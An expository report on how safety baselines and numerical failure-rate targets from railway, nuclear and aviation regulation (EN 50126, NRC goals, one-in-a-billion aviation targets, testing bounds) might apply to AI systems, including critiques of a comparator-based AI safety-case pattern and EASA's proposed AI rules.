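One careless developer can also give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards at once, which makes the least responsible company the baseline for the industry. Alternatively, companies may each accept slightly more risk, one after another, so that nobody notices the total increase. Courts may not accept a rival's carelessness as an excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all of the operators liable.

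Despite these objections, there is a reasonable case for lowering a safeguard against deliberate misuse when a rival's equally capable model is well known and free to download. The case is weak for accidents and loss of control, so a clause could apply only to misuse. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's clause made that distinction.

### A tender system without correct answers

Both marginal risk and the EU's lighter route require some measure of how the old and new systems behave. For many tasks nobody knows the right answers, so testers can't count errors. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new AI system with the process it replaces in such cases, including long-standing processes that people consider safe only by convention. A team including several of the same researchers later turned the idea into a reusable safety case pattern.

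In the pattern by Lee and colleagues, the developer claims that the new system is at least as safe as a named comparator on a particular task. It supports the claim with three kinds of measurement. Testers reword questions to see whether a system's answers stay stable, and check whether experts agree with the answers. They measure how competently the system performs tasks that matter for safety. They also have people or other AI systems try to make it fail in structured games. The developer combines the results into an index and shows, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is worse than the comparator by no more than a chosen margin. The developer also has to justify the choice of comparator, for instance by citing the comparator's record in use.

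Lee and colleagues give the example of a government agency that chooses suppliers by tender. Two officials used to score each bid independently and then resolve their differences by discussion. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced one of them. The team gave it the scoring rules but didn't train it on past decisions, because it would then have agreed with officials merely by copying them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid. Lee and colleagues describe the human process as formally accepted, but that acceptance came from procurement policy, not from a measured error rate.

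The team had both kinds of pair score 200 synthetic tenders. Two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and a human with the AI 2.8%, so

marginal risk = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

Lee and colleagues conclude that the agency can safely adopt the AI reviewer, with continued monitoring. Their formula allows for nine kinds of risk, including fairness, security and privacy, but their figures are for inconsistency.

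If the percentages are simple shares of the 200 tenders, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two processes runs from about 3.5 points below zero to 3.1 above, so the AI could be making reviews noticeably less consistent. The team also set a limit of 5% and reported that the new process met it, but they compared the limit with the new process's own rate of 2.8%, not with the difference. Used this way, the 5% is a performance goal that doesn't depend on the human baseline. If it were a margin on the difference, it would allow the new process to be inconsistent 8% of the time, well over twice the human rate.

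A bigger problem is that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. If the officials and the language model all prefer polished writing to a good price, they will agree on the wrong supplier. The team could have measured accuracy by planting mistakes in the synthetic tenders, such as an expired licence or a price that doesn't add up, and counting how many each pair found. This test wouldn't cover matters of judgement, but it would provide a reference standard for part of the task.

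Lee and colleagues' review of 112 studies on safety cases suggests that weak baselines are common. Claims that a system is "no worse than" another often leave out whether anyone had assured the comparator's safety and how far the new system may fall short of it. Lee and colleagues would require developers to declare both. But one of their own examples treats a new language model as safe because it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, which assumes that those two are safe enough. Their pattern for updated systems accepts a version with no statistically significant decline from the previous one, which leaves room for small declines to add up over successive versions, as in software updates.

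### When two systems count as the same

To reuse the evidence for one AI system to support another, one must first decide whether the two are alike in the ways that matter. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (May 2026), Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act lacks a test for this. The argument concerns systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for border control, not the general-purpose models covered by the code.

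Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment if its provider makes a "substantial modification" to it. But the Act has no rule for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. It largely leaves that question to technical standards and industry-specific rules. US device clearance uses substantial equivalence as a loose test of whether two devices are the same.

In Ferrario's example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems, A and B, to two airports. The systems use the same underlying models, are equally accurate and passed the same tests, but A works faster and costs much more. The authorities decide that speed makes no difference to passengers who are queuing anyway, so they consider the systems the same and A's higher price unjustified. The vendor replies that the faster system is a different product.

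Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function and the same list of requirements for working properly (a "trustworthiness profile"), and meet those requirements to the same degree. The profile might cover accuracy, fairness, security and how well users can understand the results. If it also includes speed, the systems are different because A is faster. Otherwise, the authorities have a good case for treating them as the same system.

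This makes the disagreement easier to settle, because both sides can check the profile. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the profile, much as a broad definition of triage let FDA treat searching for brain bleeds and searching for lung clots as the same function. Ferrario would summarise how well a system meets its requirements in a single level, which could hide differences that matter for safety. For example, two face-recognition systems could have the same level even if one misses more wanted people and the other stops more innocent ones.

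The gap probably matters less in Europe than in the United States, because a European provider doesn't need a predicate to reach the market. It matters after approval, for example when one airport's system fails and the other airport has to decide whether to switch off its own. The second airport needs to know whether its system shares the part that failed, even if the two aren't identical. An overall level of trustworthiness wouldn't show that.

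## Railways and aircraft: safety targets without a reference system

European railway law already answers Ferrario's question about the AI Act, which is when two systems are similar enough to share evidence. It also has a rule for cases where no similar system exists. Both are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the European Commission amended in 2015. The regulation covers railway changes that could affect safety, such as new signalling or software that takes over part of a driver's job.

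The company making a change first decides whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how complex and novel the change is, and whether it could monitor the new system and go back to the old one. A system that is new to the company counts as novel even if other railways already use it. The company must also count recent changes that it judged too small to matter, so several small changes can add up to a significant one. US device clearance doesn't add up changes across successive clearances in this way. The railway count restarts after each full assessment, though, so some drift is still possible.

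For a significant change, the company lists the foreseeable hazards and has three ways to show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can follow a code of practice, meaning written rules that railways widely recognise as controlling that hazard. It can compare the new system with a reference system. If neither covers the hazard, it has to estimate the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate which method the company uses.

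### What counts as a reference system

A reference system must meet stricter conditions than a predicate. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval in the country where the company plans the change. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system.

The old metal hips at the start of the ASR's line would probably not have qualified as references, because their makers had abandoned them after too many needed revision. ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries, would be a doubtful reference for a program that looks for bleeding. A device that reached the market last month couldn't be a reference, because it has no record in use. Railways can still build chains of comparisons, because a system that passes by comparison may later become a reference, but each reference needs its own record in service.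 The rules also allow no margin for a new system to be less safe than its reference. Where the two differ, the company must show at least the same level of safety or add measures to deal with the difference.

*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) applies these rules to a system that watches the track, sounds the horn and brakes. It found no standards for that job, so the developer could not use a code of practice. The developer could still compare the system with a human driver, which 510(k) would not allow, or calculate how many people the system would kill per hour of operation. If the system also had to spot an obstacle a mile ahead in the dark, which no driver can do, the developer could use only the calculation.

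### The railway targets

For failures of electrical, electronic and software functions, the regulation sets a number:

| Worst credible result of the failure | Target for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Several deaths, in an accident that typically affects many people | At most 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per operating hour |
| At least one death, in an accident that typically affects very few people | At most 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) per operating hour |

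A company that shows its system meets the target doesn't have to reduce that risk further. The targets apply to each function separately. They don't cover purely mechanical parts or the railway as a whole. For other hazards, the company may estimate the risk in words instead of numbers.

The European Commission also allowed exceptions to its numerical target, based on a country's existing level of safety. A member state can demand a stricter target if it needs one to maintain that level, and a company can use a looser one if it shows that the level will not fall.

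### Minimum endogenous mortality

A regulator could derive a safety target for a new technology from the risk of death that people already face. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a way to do this, called minimum endogenous mortality.

It starts with the age group least likely to die. In rich countries these are children between about 5 and 15, and the standard puts their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology may add only a small fraction to this, usually one twentieth, on the reasoning that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. So the limit is

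2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1/20 = 10⁻⁵

or one death a year for every 100,000 people exposed. For someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains, that is 2 in 100 million per hour. A risk that is small for the safest group will be smaller still in proportion to the risks that everyone else faces.

Unlike the 80% goals for diagnostic AI, this figure has a published derivation, so people can dispute each step. The weakest step is allowing each system one-twentieth of the baseline risk. If 20 systems each used their full allowance, a child's risk of dying would double, and nobody counts the systems. The baseline is also out of date. In much of western Europe, the death rate at these ages is now about half what the standard assumes, so a new calculation would give a limit of about 5 in a million. This change in the baseline favours safety, but only if regulators recalculate the limit.

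The limit also covers only the risk to a single person, which Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022) calls individual risk, and not societal risk, the risk to a group. A railway with 10 million passengers could kill 100 of them a year and stay within the limit, and an AI system with a billion users could kill 10,000.

### The US nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also set its goals as a fraction of existing risks, but the fraction was much smaller. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

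Accidents killed about 40 in every 100,000 Americans in 1986, so the first goal allowed about 4 deaths a year per 10 million people, which is 25 times stricter than the railway standard. Cancer killed almost 200 in every 100,000, so the second goal allowed about 2 deaths a year per million people. The 0.1% was also a judgement, and many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have made both limits ten times looser.

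A safety goal defined as a fraction of another risk changes whenever that risk changes. By 2023 the US accidental death rate had risen to about 66 in 100,000, largely because of drug overdoses. If overdoses count as accidents, the limit for reactors would have risen by about two thirds, although nothing about reactors had changed. A regulator can prevent this by calculating the limit once and keeping it fixed. The NRC's policy was not a regulation, but it influenced later decisions, including analyses of whether existing plants needed changes.

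### Special conditions for new aircraft features

Aircraft regulators base their detailed design rules largely on existing aircraft. When a maker adds a novel or unusual feature that the rules don't cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can write special conditions for that design. Under the US rule, these conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations, so the FAA doesn't need to find a similar machine for comparison.

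Boeing's 787 shows how hard it is to know whether a new feature reaches that level. Its large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, and in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions that required a design that prevented uncontrolled overheating. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft overheated within ten days of each other, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the installation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had considered and ruled out the possibility that overheating could spread from one battery cell to the next.

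The special condition itself was sensible. It named the right danger, but the evidence that Boeing had dealt with that danger was wrong.

### One in a billion

Aviation also has targets for failure rates. A catastrophic failure, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this figure with AI rules, which have no verifiable thresholds.

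The number comes from past accidents. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. That made one system-related accident in 10 million hours, which new designs were not supposed to exceed. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

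10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The 100 was as much a convention as the railway standard's 20 systems.

The target also applies only if someone has classified the failure as catastrophic. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the industry's software standard, but this is true only if software failure is defined narrowly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. The program followed its specification. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would react quickly, so the program didn't have to meet the strictest target.

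### How much testing a target needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the source of the 3,000 runs needed to show that a generative medical device gives a dangerous answer less than once in 1,000 times. If each trial is an hour of operation, the bound gives the testing time for each target. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

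| Target per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single aircraft would need more than 340,000 years of continuous flight to reach 3 billion hours. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Engineers therefore test the system's parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities, instead of trying to show one in a billion by running the whole system. If two independent computers each fail once in 32,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that each computer meets the 32,000-hour figure takes roughly 95,000 hours of testing, which is feasible.

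The same approach can work for the train that detects obstacles. Suppose it meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and every miss kills one person. To stay within 1 death in 10 million hours, it may miss at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, so the developer needs to test it on 3,000 obstacles without a miss. Meeting that many in normal service would take the same 30 million hours as before, but a railway can stage them in a few months. The estimated death rate then also depends on the assumed frequency of obstacles and number of deaths per miss. If real obstacles turn up once in 2,000 hours, the death rate will be five times the estimate.

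Neither railways nor aviation relies on a measured failure rate alone for ordinary software. A programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions come up, whereas a worn part fails at random. The European Commission requires companies to control such mistakes through development processes that match the strictness of the target. In aviation, DO-178 requires developers to trace every requirement to the code and test that the code meets it.

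### Why AI is harder to test

The calculation for two computers is invalid if both run the same neural network, since an image that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the other. Two different networks trained on similar data may also make some of the same mistakes. If only 1 in 100 of one computer's failures also affects the other, the pair will fail together about 300 times as often as the target allows.

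The trials may not be independent either. If low sun makes the network miss a runway in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next hundred as well. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3 billion in about 83,000 hours, but counting each as a trial could overstate the evidence. Thousands of hours over the same few airports in good weather also provide far fewer independent trials than the number of pictures suggests.

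The 3/n bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose a network has no failures in 3 million hours of testing, which puts its failure rate below one per million hours. Delivery drones, which the test never included, then become common near airports. The network now encounters them in 1% of its flying time, and fails once in every 1,000 of those hours. The unchanged network's overall failure rate is now at least one per 100,000 hours, ten times the bound.

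If the maker does change it, the hours flown with the old version are not direct evidence about the new one. With an update every three months, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would collect 750,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is below 4 in a million per hour, a limit 4,000 times the target for a catastrophic failure.

Checking the development process reveals less about a neural network than about ordinary software, because no engineer can trace a particular weight back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European study of neural networks in aviation, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Once a network stops learning, it normally gives the same output for the same input, although the paper also objects that networks don't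 behave deterministically.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used the program Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Such a proof covers every input in a defined range, including those that testing would miss. Proof works here because the inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and engineers can state exactly what the network should do with them. It would be much harder for a network that recognizes runways, because engineers would have to define every image that contains one.

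### What aviation authorities propose for AI

EASA began applying its first two concept papers on AI before it had any binding rules for the technology. According to its May 2023 roadmap, it was already using them, through special conditions, in certification projects for systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun warnings and detection of other traffic as the likely first uses. In both, the AI warns a pilot, who still flies the aircraft.

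On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed NPA 2025-07, its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. In its summary, EASA expects the rules to "maintain the current level of safety". In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in operation. Makers could retrain the system offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process, with monitoring in service, as FDA is considering for generative medical devices. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to each area of aviation.

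The limit on criticality is probably the most important of these measures. If AI doesn't perform functions whose failure would be catastrophic, nobody has to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. In theory, a human check also reduces the testing needed. If a pilot catches 99% of an AI system's dangerous errors, the system can fail 100 times as often, and the testing falls from 3 billion hours to 30 million. But that assumes the pilot stays alert while monitoring a system that is almost always right. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

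The same paper states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it gives no failure rate for a neural network. Instead, it lists the kinds of evidence authorities should ask for, including representative data, tests of unusual conditions and a link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In Halldale's article, the association argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

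EASA is nevertheless preparing for more independent systems. In June 2026 it published a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) that covers "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that 2035 is the earliest EASA expects to approve systems that share decisions with humans, and 2050 the earliest for systems that humans can't override.

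The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the documents from both agencies as initial guidance. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its US-based counterpart SAE are preparing a more detailed standard. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft on October 2, 2026, with publication planned for December 31.

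### Comparison with background risk

All of these targets depend on a baseline. The railway standard compares a new technology with the death rate of children, the NRC compared the risks of reactors with those of other accidents and cancers, and the aviation figure comes from the accident record of earlier airliners. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists four principles, including minimum endogenous mortality, that developers of automated driving can use to justify a remaining risk, and says that all of them need a benchmark.

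One of the four, "as low as reasonably practicable", seems to be an exception. It requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until further reduction is impracticable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that this can be too strict for new technology, because it can require a developer to improve a system that is already safe enough. It can also be too lax, because it can allow a dangerous system if nobody yet knows a practicable way to make it safer.

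Background risk, like the care that patients would get without a device, is available as a baseline even for a novel task. It suits trains, aircraft and reactors, whose failures cause deaths that are usually easy to recognise, but it suits medical AI less well. Suppose a program advises heart patients, 2% of whom die each year anyway, and a regulator limits it to one extra death per 100,000 patients a year. A one-year randomised trial would need about 3 billion patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that excess. The maker would instead have to ask clinicians to judge, for each death, whether the patient would have lived without the program's advice.
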